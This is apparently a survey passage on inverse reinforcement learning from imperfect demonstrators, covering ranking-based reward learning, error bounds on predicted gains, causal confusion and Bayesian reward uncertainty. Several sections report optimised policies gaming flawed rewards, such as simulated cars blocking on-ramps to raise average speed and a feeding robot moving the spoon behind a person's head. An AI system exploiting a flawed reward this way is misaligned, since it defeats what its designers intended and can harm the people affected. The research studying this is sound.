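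Crowley and colleagues didn't train a policy on the new reward, so they didn't test whether it would lead to better play. They played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, drawing one and losing one. The paper presents these games as evidence that the method learns accurate rewards, but the boats were running the copied policy.

Ranking by added noise can also fail when the demonstrator has a consistent physical limit. In Li and colleagues' experiments with demonstrators who could make only small movements, SSRR failed to learn a successful policy. The two bad junctions suggest a possible reason. If the random actions come from the robot's full range, large movements appear mainly in the noisy runs. A reward fitted to those runs will then penalize large movements, including the quick, direct ones that would beat the demonstrator.

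Collecting more demonstrations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues prove that rewards fitted with this kind of ranking loss can keep a fixed error even when some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. In their constructed examples, the truly optimal policy always scores at least a fixed amount below whichever policy scores highest under the fitted reward.

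Some recent comparisons leave out D-REX. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses T-REX as a baseline rather than D-REX, on the grounds that D-REX has the same loss and only adds a way to generate rankings. This choice is reasonable for comparing losses, but it leaves D-REX's assumption about noise untested.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, avoid that assumption by using differences in skill between demonstrators instead of artificial noise. They model each demonstrator's data as a mixture of the same two behaviours, one optimal and one not, in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and use its predictions to separate the two behaviours.

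The separation doesn't show which of the two behaviours is good, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to label at least one example.

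## When a predicted improvement is a real one

In the honking example, the fitted reward predicted a gain but the optimised policy got worse, even though every ranking behind the reward was correct. Before acting on such a prediction, a user would want to know whether its error could be larger than the predicted gain. That depends on how far the fitted reward could be from the true one and how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's.

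### Weighing the gain against the possible error

Let e be the largest difference between r_fit and r_true for any state and action, and let κ be the total difference between the two occupancies (their L1 distance):

κ = Σ |d_π(s, a) − d_D(s, a)|

κ is 0 if the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator and 2 if the two have no state-action pair in common. If the commuter moves 20% of trips from B to A, κ is 0.4, because A gains 0.2 and B loses 0.2.

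The true gain is the predicted gain plus a correction for the error in the reward:

true gain = r_fit · (d_π − d_D) + (r_true − r_fit) · (d_π − d_D)
≥ predicted gain − κe

The second line holds because each change in occupancy is multiplied by an error of at most e. All returns here include the factor of 1 − γ, so gains are measured in reward per step.

Suppose the fitted reward is wrong by at most 0.1 anywhere. A policy with a predicted gain of 0.06 and a κ of 0.4 has a true gain of at least 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. A version of that policy with more changes has a predicted gain of 0.07 and a κ of 0.8. Its true gain could be as low as 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.01, so the test does not guarantee an improvement. The extra changes added 0.01 to the predicted gain but 0.04 to the possible error.

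The bolder policy may fail the test and still match or beat the demonstrator. *FERPO* (2026) makes this point about a similar condition for reinforcement learning updates, which requires the predicted improvement to exceed a bound on the prediction error.

If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, the predicted gain is never positive, so predicted gain − κe is never positive either. The test therefore can't certify an improvement, however accurate the reward is.

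The test also needs the fitted reward to be in the same units as the true one. Rankings alone don't fix the scale, so someone has to set it before a figure like e = 0.1 means anything. (A constant offset is harmless. Both occupancies sum to one, so adding 5 to every reward changes no gain.)

### Staying near the data

A small κ keeps the possible error small, but it also limits the possible gain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true gain can't exceed κ/2, because the new policy has moved κ/2 of its time from some states and actions to others, and at best each move replaces a reward of 0 with 1. A policy with κ = 0.4 can gain at most 0.2, and one with κ = 0.02 at most 0.01.

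Staying close to the demonstrator doesn't by itself help a policy pass the test. Suppose the learner tosses a coin before each run to choose between the bolder policy and the demonstrator's. This halves both the predicted gain and κ, to 0.035 and 0.4, and the guarantee is still negative, at −0.005. To pass, a policy needs a predicted gain of more than e for each unit of κ. Staying close helps if the learner drops the changes with the smallest predicted gains, or if the reward is more accurate near the data.

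The reward usually is more accurate there. A single bound for all states is often unrealistic, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out, because a reward that works well on familiar behaviour can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount elsewhere. They assume instead that the fitted and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the behaviour of some base policy, which here would be the demonstrator's. They prove that:

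true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [predicted gain / σ_fit − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

σ_true and σ_fit are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the demonstrator's behaviour. χ² is another measure of how far the occupancies differ:

χ² = Σ d_π(s, a)² / d_D(s, a) − 1

The χ² divergence grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the demonstrator rarely did. The commuter drives A on 10% of days, B on 80% and C on 10%. Replacing the C trips with A trips gives a χ² of 0.2, while driving A every day gives 9. With a correlation of 0.9, the predicted gain has to exceed 0.19 standard deviations in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

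For the commuter who drives B every day, any use of A makes χ² infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing about switching to the better route. The correlation also depends on the true reward, so someone has to know or assume what the correlation is.

Limiting how much a policy's actions change is a poor substitute for limiting how much its state occupancy changes, because small changes in action accumulate. A standard lemma, restated in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), bounds the change in occupancy at 2γδ/(1 − γ) when the policy shifts at most a share δ of its action probability in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, almost the maximum possible change of 2. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

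They optimised flawed rewards in several simulated tasks, with and without a penalty for departing from the base policy. The rewards were hand-written rather than inferred from behaviour, but optimising them carries the same risk. The table shows true returns, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on changed actions | Penalty on changed occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
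|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flowed freely. With the χ² occupancy penalty, every policy beat the base policy. The penalty recovered about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic task, perhaps because the best policy there differs greatly from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength in each case, which a user couldn't identify without the true reward.

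### How bad the demonstrator has to be

The κe test takes a particular policy and compares it with the demonstrator. In their D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues ask how far below the best possible policy a demonstrator must be before the learned policy is certain to do better. Writing J for the true return without the factor of 1 − γ, their sufficient condition is:

J(best policy) − J(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

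The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the true return that the demonstrator loses by not following the best policy.

‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the fitted reward in any state, the same quantity as e. A policy could have that error at every step, for a discounted total of ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 is there because the fitted reward may be too high for the learned policy and too low for the best one.

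ε_Φ is the largest gap in any single feature total between the learned policy and the best one. The theorem assumes that the fitted reward is a weighted sum of features and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so differences in the features can't cost more than ε_Φ.

The proof shows that the right-hand side is an upper limit on the learned policy's own shortfall. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger, the learned policy must be better. (The last line of the proof has a minus sign where the theorem has a plus, but the steps before it support the plus.)

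With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.05 and a feature gap of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. The theorem then gives no guarantee of beating a demonstrator who scores 9, even if the best policy scores 10.

This calculation is pessimistic. In reward per step, the error term is 2e, which is the κe penalty with κ at its maximum of 2, so the theorem allows for a learned policy that has nothing in common with the best one. The theorem also doesn't use the fact that the learner optimises the fitted reward. If the optimiser finds the policy with the highest fitted return, the best policy can be ahead only because of errors in the reward. The feature gap can then be removed from the calculation, and a shortfall above 1.0 is enough.

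Demonstrations alone can't establish that the condition holds. The shortfall and the feature gap both depend on the truly best policy, and the reward error depends on the true reward in every state, including unvisited ones. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, the shortfall is zero and the condition can't hold.

Outside knowledge, such as a chess rating or a game's record score, can sometimes show that a player is far from the best possible. But it doesn't limit the error in the inferred reward, which tends to be largest for the behaviour that an optimiser pushes the policy towards.

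### Features that happen to accompany success

A fitted reward can agree with almost every comparison in its data and still be badly wrong elsewhere. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this problem. Causal confusion here means that the reward depends on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data.

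They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and added different amounts of noise to its actions, which gave 324 trajectories. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs correctly and fitted a neural network to the labels with the usual pairwise loss. They then optimised a policy for the fitted reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

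| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Predicted gain over the policy trained on the true reward | True gain over that policy | Success rate, fitted reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | +41.6 | −37.2 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | +153.1 | −156.4 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | +6.3 | −295.6 | 1% | 97% |

The fitted reward predicted an improvement in all three tasks, but the policy was much worse each time. The optimiser had worked, since its policies scored higher on the fitted reward than the good policies did.

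In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in high-reward states, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. The resulting error e is small on the recorded trajectories but large in the states the optimiser reaches. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.01 adds at most 0.05 to the reward if recorded speeds never exceed 5, but it adds 1 if the robot spins at 100.

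The true reward for reaching doesn't depend on joint speed. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractor features, and removing them greatly improved the policy. In feeding, by contrast, the network misused a relevant feature. Nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so spoons that were further back were also closer to the mouth. The network rewarded moving the spoon further back, and the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head.

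More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised accuracy on the reaching task from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 (its success rate rose from 4% to 10%). When the researchers added errors to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

They also tried to keep the policy near the data by penalising unfamiliar behaviour with a second network, but the results got worse. They had trained this network in advance and left it fixed, so the optimiser could find behaviour that exploited errors in both networks. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs as the policy changed, which may be why their penalty worked.

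Information that separates the features does help. In one task from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good run ends with the agent standing at the goal, the data don't show whether the reward is for reaching the goal or for having still water. In the paper's method, a judge ranks the runs that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, but the evidence is modest because each method was run only five times.

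The judge can also say why one trajectory is better. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task. A reward fitted to camera images of the pulling task ranked every familiar pair correctly, but only 5% of pairs after the colours were swapped. Training on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, raised this to 59%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison, and making the reward differences depend mainly on that reason, raised it to about 98%.

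A reason like this rules out rewards that the original comparisons allowed, as the extra judgement did for the honking driver. However, a program wrote these reasons, so they were always correct.

### Reward models with little experience of failure

Robotics researchers now build general-purpose reward models that watch a video of a robot, read an instruction such as "pour the nuts onto the plate", and score the robot's progress. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them:

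- ReWind learns mostly from successful demonstrations. Its target score for each moment is the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed, and it learns to give zero to artificially altered copies.
- GVL asks a general AI model, in this case GPT-5 from 2025, to analyse the video and score each frame.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on automatically generated progress labels.

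The researchers compared the models' rankings with human judgements of real robots in seven kinds of task. The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the right order for picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

The errors tended to score bad behaviour too highly. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl, despite an instruction to avoid the bowl. In another, it spilled nuts outside the plate. The scores kept rising through the collision in all three models, and through the spill in two of them. This kind of error is easy to understand in ReWind, because its training target rises steadily over a successful demonstration, so a robot that appears to be getting on with the task earns more as time passes.

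Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's instructions, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on subtle ones such as tool use. Accuracy on the subtle tasks improved only when the instructions also included a failed run with a score for every moment. The improvement was about 10% on pouring and tool use.

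No one had recorded such detailed scores, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of runs ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. Human judgement therefore determined which scores counted as right. The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would catch failures in a new task. The researchers also didn't optimise a policy for the improved scores, which would have been a harder test than ranking existing videos.

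They consider having the reward model output an uncertainty estimate as an alternative to collecting failures. They object that a model trained only on successes cannot estimate how often it misclassifies a failure as a success.

### A distribution over rewards

A learner that has both good and bad examples can express some of its uncertainty with Bayesian IRL, but the ordinary version has to solve a new planning problem for every reward it considers. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this cost by using ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, works as follows:

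1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations and their rankings, partly by having it predict actions and later frames, so that it turns each screen into 64 numerical features.
2. Freeze the features, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them.
3. Draw a large sample of weight vectors, favouring those that make the rankings probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Run any policy of interest to estimate its feature totals, and multiply them by each weight vector to get a range of possible returns.

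Because the features are fixed, checking a new weight vector takes only a few multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes, whereas ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours for each.

The spread of a policy's predicted returns across the sampled rewards can expose a policy that exploits the reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out after almost 100,000 steps, with a true score of zero. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. But its 5th percentile (the return exceeded under 95% of the sampled rewards) was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player. Merely staying alive raised the return under some sampled rewards and lowered it under others, and the long run magnified the difference.

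In Breakout, the same check would have rejected the best policy. The table gives predicted returns before and after the researchers added two rankings, one placing the optimised policy above all the demonstrations and the other placing the policy that never released the ball below them.

| Breakout policy | True score | Average before | 5th percentile before | Average after | 5th percentile after |
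|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Optimised for the fitted reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the new rankings, a cautious user would have preferred even the policy that never played to the one that scored 401. The best demonstration had scored only 32 and never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the earlier rankings didn't establish that hitting those bricks was good. The uncertainty was justified, and removing it required a judge who had seen the new behaviour.

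A claim to beat the demonstrator should be judged by the policy's gain under each sampled reward, w · (μ(π) − μ_D), where μ again stands for feature totals. Two policies can each have a very uncertain return even when one of them is better under nearly all the sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues report each policy's return separately, which is a less direct test. In Enduro, for example, even a good human demonstration had a 5th-percentile return of −113, although the method correctly ranked it above three worse ones.

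The sample covers only rewards that the frozen features can express. For example, the commuter's ranking of B above C left the weight on A's toll open. If tolls are one of the features, the sampled rewards will give A a wide range of scores, and its 5th percentile will be low. If the only feature is time, every reward that fits the ranking will score A highest, and the method will report near-certainty that A is best even though the commuter may hate it.

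The spread also depends on the model of the judge. A higher inverse temperature gives the rankings more weight, so the sampled rewards agree more closely, whether or not the judge is that reliable. If the judge has a consistent bias, more rankings will concentrate the samples around the wrong reward.

The κe test allows for what the features miss. Suppose a policy with κ = 0.4 has a predicted gain of at least 0.05 per step under 95% of the sampled rewards, and the part of the true reward that the features can't express is never larger than 0.1. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.1 leaves a gain of at least 0.01 per step. But the 0.1 has to come from someone who knows the task. It can't be estimated from the sampled rewards, because they all use the same 64 features.

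## Replacing optimality with error bounds or known directions of improvement

An error bound or a known direction of improvement can replace the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Someone who knows the task may find it easier to judge the demonstrator than to judge the error in a fitted reward. For example, they might be confident that a driver wastes at most ten minutes a day (an error bound), or that fewer collisions are better, other things being equal (a known direction of improvement).

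### A demonstrator at most ε short of the best

Suppose someone declares that no available policy has a true return more than ε above the demonstrator's. A reward is then feasible if it keeps the demonstrator within the same allowance:

R(d_D; ε) = { r : r · d − r · d_D ≤ ε for every attainable d }

The algorithm takes r_fit from this set, so for any policy π:

predicted gain of π = r_fit · (d_π − d_D) ≤ ε

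Let ε be the declared limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. Setting ε to 0 gives the same feasible set of rewards as assuming an optimal demonstrator, and no policy can beat the demonstrator under any reward in that set. A positive ε allows a predicted gain of at most ε.

An error bound doesn't determine which route the gain should come from. Suppose the commuter's true values for routes A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, scaled to sum to one. Driving B every day falls 0.1 short of the best, so a correct bound is ε = 0.1. With this bound, the true reward is feasible, and it implies that switching to A would gain 0.1. But the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 are also feasible, and they imply the same gain from switching to C, which would actually lose 0.3. Averaging over all feasible rewards doesn't help, because the log contains no trips on A or C to distinguish them. They get the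 same average value, and B gets a higher one.

### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues use several demonstrators, each with a separate bound, and keep only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Suppose a second driver wants the same things from a commute and takes A on 60% of days and C on 40%. This driver's true return is 0.34, which is worse than the commuter's 0.4 and falls 0.16 short of the best. A bound of 0.16 for this driver rules out the mistaken values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which the commuter's log allowed, because under them the second driver would be 0.24 short.

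Adding a demonstrator never makes the feasible set larger. It makes the set smaller exactly when some reward that is still feasible puts the new demonstrator's shortfall above the declared bound. There is also a simpler test. Let u be the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and n the number of pairs already visited. The set shrinks if:

ε_new < u / n

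This works because a reward of 1/n on every visited pair and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, while the new one loses u/n. For the second driver, u and n are both 1, so any bound below 1 is enough. With 1,000 visited pairs and u = 0.2, the bound would have to be below 0.0002. (That is less strict than it looks, because the rewards sum to one over all pairs and are therefore tiny as well.)

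### Two guarantees, and what they leave open

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as a gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy can fall short under any feasible reward. With only the commuter's log, the gap is 1, because the values 0, 1 and 0 are feasible. Adding the second driver reduces it to 0.27.

Their first guarantee depends on how close the demonstrators are to optimal behaviour:

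gap ≤ the smallest value of (‖d_mix − d_best‖₁ + ε_mix)

Here d_best is the optimal policy's occupancy, d_mix is any mixture of the demonstrators' occupancies, and ε_mix is the same mixture of their bounds. For the two drivers, the smallest value is 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96, which comes from using the second driver alone. This is far above the actual gap, so the guarantee is useful mainly when some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally.

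The second guarantee depends on coverage. Take any reward r under which the optimal policy falls more than δ short. The theorem requires some demonstrator k, and some other reward r′ that does make the optimal policy optimal, to satisfy two conditions:

- under r′, demonstrator k's shortfall is within δ of the bound ε_k
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r than under r′

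Demonstrator k's shortfall under r is then the sum of three parts:

(optimal policy's shortfall under r) + (increase in its lead over k) + (k's shortfall under r′)
> δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k

So r violates k's bound and drops out. If this works for every such r, the gap is at most δ.

Kim and colleagues say this guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator. That is true of behaviour, since the demonstrators can act quite differently from the optimal policy, but it is less true of returns. A constant reward satisfies every bound, and so does a nearly constant one, whichever routes it favours. For example, rewards of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41 for routes A, B and C make A worst and C best, yet the commuter falls only 0.10 short of the best return and the second driver only 0.08. Unless the bounds are too loose to be useful, such rewards keep the gap from falling below the smallest declared bound. A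 gap of 0.01 therefore requires a demonstrator whose return is within 0.01 of the best.

Nearly constant rewards also limit what error bounds can justify. If every bound is above zero, each possible change in the commuter's behaviour is a loss under at least one feasible reward. Bounds alone therefore can't establish that a policy beats the commuter. The learner also needs a constraint that requires one way of driving to be better than another by a definite amount.

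Suppose a third driver takes B on 40% of days and C on 60%, and someone who knows what these drivers want judges the second driver's commute to be better than the third's by at least 0.1. (The true difference is 0.12.) Writing r_A, r_B and r_C for the route values, this means:

0.4 · (r_A − r_B) + 0.2 · (r_A − r_C) ≥ 0.1

The second driver takes C on 40% of days and, by the error bound, loses at most 0.16 by doing so, so A is worth at most 0.4 more than C. The second term is therefore at most 0.08, the first is at least 0.02, and r_A − r_B is at least 0.05. Under every remaining reward, moving the commuter to A now gains at least 0.05. The true gain is 0.1.

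Neither of the other drivers does as well as the commuter, so copying them wouldn't have helped. The error bound is needed because the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would otherwise satisfy the comparison and predict no gain.

### When numbers outweigh quality

Kim and colleagues construct a case against ranking methods, and another in which the error of maximum-entropy IRL stays fixed no matter how close the best demonstrator is to optimal.

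The maximum-entropy case has two actions. One demonstrator takes the better action 99% of the time and has an error bound of 0.01. Many others always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, which on this scale rules out no reward function. The feasible set therefore depends only on the good demonstrator, and within it the worse action's reward can exceed the better action's by at most about 0.01. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the pooled choices of all the demonstrators, so with enough bad ones it infers a reward that favors the worse action by any amount less than 1.

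The proof fixes each demonstrator's inverse temperature in advance, using the declared bounds, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate how precise each demonstrator is, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's.

The example against ranking has three actions and is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second best, and one always takes the worst. The learner gets three correct comparisons, each placing one of the better demonstrators above the worst. Two of the three favor the second-best action, so the pairwise loss gives it all the reward. But the comparisons omit that the best demonstrator beats the two middling ones, and adding those two comparisons moves all the reward to the best action. The feasible-set method also gets an error bound of zero for the best demonstrator, which amounts to labeling that demonstrator optimal.

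### Portals and arithmetic tools

Even a small feasible set usually contains many rewards, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a baseline policy by the most, where the baseline is known or assumed to be much worse. This avoids constant rewards, but it adds another judgement about how good the demonstrator is, similar to D-REX's assumption that the demonstrator beats random play.

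They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. In another, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the fitted reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

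| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

When each demonstrator knows only one portal, 19 out of 20 ignore any given portal. Maximum-entropy IRL treats their choices as evidence against using it, so adding demonstrators barely helps. The feasible-set method allows only rewards that keep the one demonstrator who does use the portal within the declared bound, which limits how heavily the reward can penalise using it.

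The measure has a weakness, since a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The rule for choosing a reward makes a constant one unlikely, but a low error still doesn't show that an optimiser would find the portals. The researchers didn't report the true return of a policy trained on the fitted reward.

Their second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic questions that take between one and five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The researchers trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method did so 70.2% of the time on average, and its success rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse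 than guessing.

The choice of baseline probably explains part of this result. The baseline answer had "unknown" in place of every tool, so it contained the same mistakes as the demonstrators. Rewarding the demonstrators' lead over it largely cancels those mistakes and leaves the calls they got right. Maximum entropy had no such baseline, and the experiment doesn't separate the baseline's effect from that of the error bounds.

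### Where the bounds come from

All of these guarantees assume that the declared bounds are true. If someone declares that the commuter is at most 0.05 short of optimal when the real figure is 0.1, the bound permanently rules out the true reward, as assuming exact optimality did. A bound that is too loose keeps the true reward but rules out fewer wrong ones.

The bounds can never contradict each other, because a constant reward satisfies them all, so a contradiction can't reveal that a bound is wrong. Someone might become suspicious if they declared both the commuter and the second driver optimal and found that only a constant reward fit, but declaring only the commuter optimal gives no such sign.

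Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them, starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. But measuring that performance requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad. In both experiments they used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals, so they didn't test separate estimates of each demonstrator's shortfall.

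The declared bound must also be in the units of the unknown reward. Ten minutes is a meaningful bound if only time matters, but if scenery and tolls matter too, it is harder to say how much worse a commute could be than the best one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one expert is optimal and that each of the others falls short by at most a known amount. Its example is a racing team that records professionals, test drivers and trainees. Any feasible reward must still make the optimal expert's behavior optimal, so none can justify beating that expert. A learner can expect to beat the trainees, but it could do that by copying the professional.

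The weaker drivers also limit how bad the actions that the expert avoids can be. Suppose the expert takes action 1 in some state and another driver, at most ξ worse, always takes action 2. Poiani and colleagues show that action 2 can then be at most ξ worse than action 1. If the other driver takes action 2 on only a quarter of visits, the limit can be as loose as 4ξ. If the expert's preferred action became unavailable, the learner would then know something about how much worse the alternatives are. A driver who behaves exactly like the expert adds no information. Learning from drivers who choose among many actions at random can also take far more data, because the learner has to estimate how often they take each one.

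### Knowing which features are good

Error bounds limit the demonstrator's mistakes but don't indicate what would be better. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) adds that information by assuming it is known whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. The purpose of this assumption is to remove the ceiling that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching puts on the learner's performance.

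They define each feature so that more of it is better, which means the true weights can't be negative, and scale the weights to sum to one. The learner then solves:

v* = max over policies π, min over weights w, of w · (μ(π) − μ_D)

As before, μ lists a policy's feature totals. This is a game in which the learner chooses a policy (or a random mixture of policies) and an opponent chooses the feature weights under which that choice compares worst with the demonstrator. The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least. So v* is the largest gain the learner can achieve on every feature at once.

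v* can't be negative, because the learner can always match the demonstrator. If v* is positive, the learner's true gain is at least v*, whatever the true weights are.

Take a cyclist who always rides through the back streets, and score three routes from 0 to 1 for speed and safety:

| Choice | Speed | Safety | Gain in speed | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets (demonstrator) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
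| Main road | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Canal path | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Main road and canal path, half the time each | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Neither alternative is better on both speed and safety, but alternating between them is, so v* is 0.1. The learner can guarantee this gain without knowing how the cyclist weighs the two. The guarantee is conservative, since a cyclist who cared only about speed would gain 0.4 on the main road.

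If nobody knows whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. A policy can't gain on both, so v* falls to zero. The learner goes back to copying if every feature is uncertain in this way, but may still be able to improve if only one is. For example, a learner unsure whether the cyclist likes safety could take the main road two-thirds of the time and the canal path the rest, which leaves safety at 0.4 and raises speed to 0.7.

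Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats two steps. It finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight from the features on which that policy does well compared with the demonstrator to those on which it lags. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested it in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

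| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
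| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, so the learner drove equally well with a terrible demonstrator and with none. This is because the improvement came from the signs of the features, and a demonstration in this method only sets a minimum for each feature. The fast demonstrator made the learner less safe, since the learner had to keep its speed up in case speed was all that mattered, and the learner still hit a car every two seconds.

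The bad demonstrator was trying to hit cars and leave the road, and the learner did much worse by that driver's own aims. Abbeel and Ng's method would have inferred a positive weight on collisions from the same driving, but here the learner follows the assumed signs of the weights even when the demonstrations contradict them. Most people would want that from a car, but if the assumed signs were wrong, the learner would also go against a good driver.

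Some features have no fixed sign. For example, a passenger may prefer 60 miles an hour to both 30 and 90. The designer could use the distance from 60 as a feature instead, but would have to know that 60 is the right speed.

### Beating each demonstration

The game compares the learner with the average demonstration. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) sets the more demanding goal of beating every demonstration. One trajectory Pareto dominates another if none of its costs is higher. It is then at least as good under any non-negative weighting of those costs, even if the demonstrator weighted them differently on different days.

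Dominating every demonstration is often impossible, so they minimise a measure of how far the learner is from doing so, called subdominance. For cost k, with f_k as the total for a trajectory, it is:

max(0, α_k · (f_k(learner) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1)

The measure reaches zero once the learner beats the demonstration by a margin of 1/α_k. The algorithm combines it across costs, averages it over demonstrations and adjusts α_k during training.

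Suppose α_k is 0.5, so the margin is 2, and the learner's cost is 7. The subdominance is zero against a demonstration with a cost of 10, and 1.5 against one with a cost of 6. The good demonstrations therefore drive training and the poor ones have no effect, even though nobody has ranked them. In feature matching, by contrast, a very poor demonstration worsens the average that the learner tries to match.

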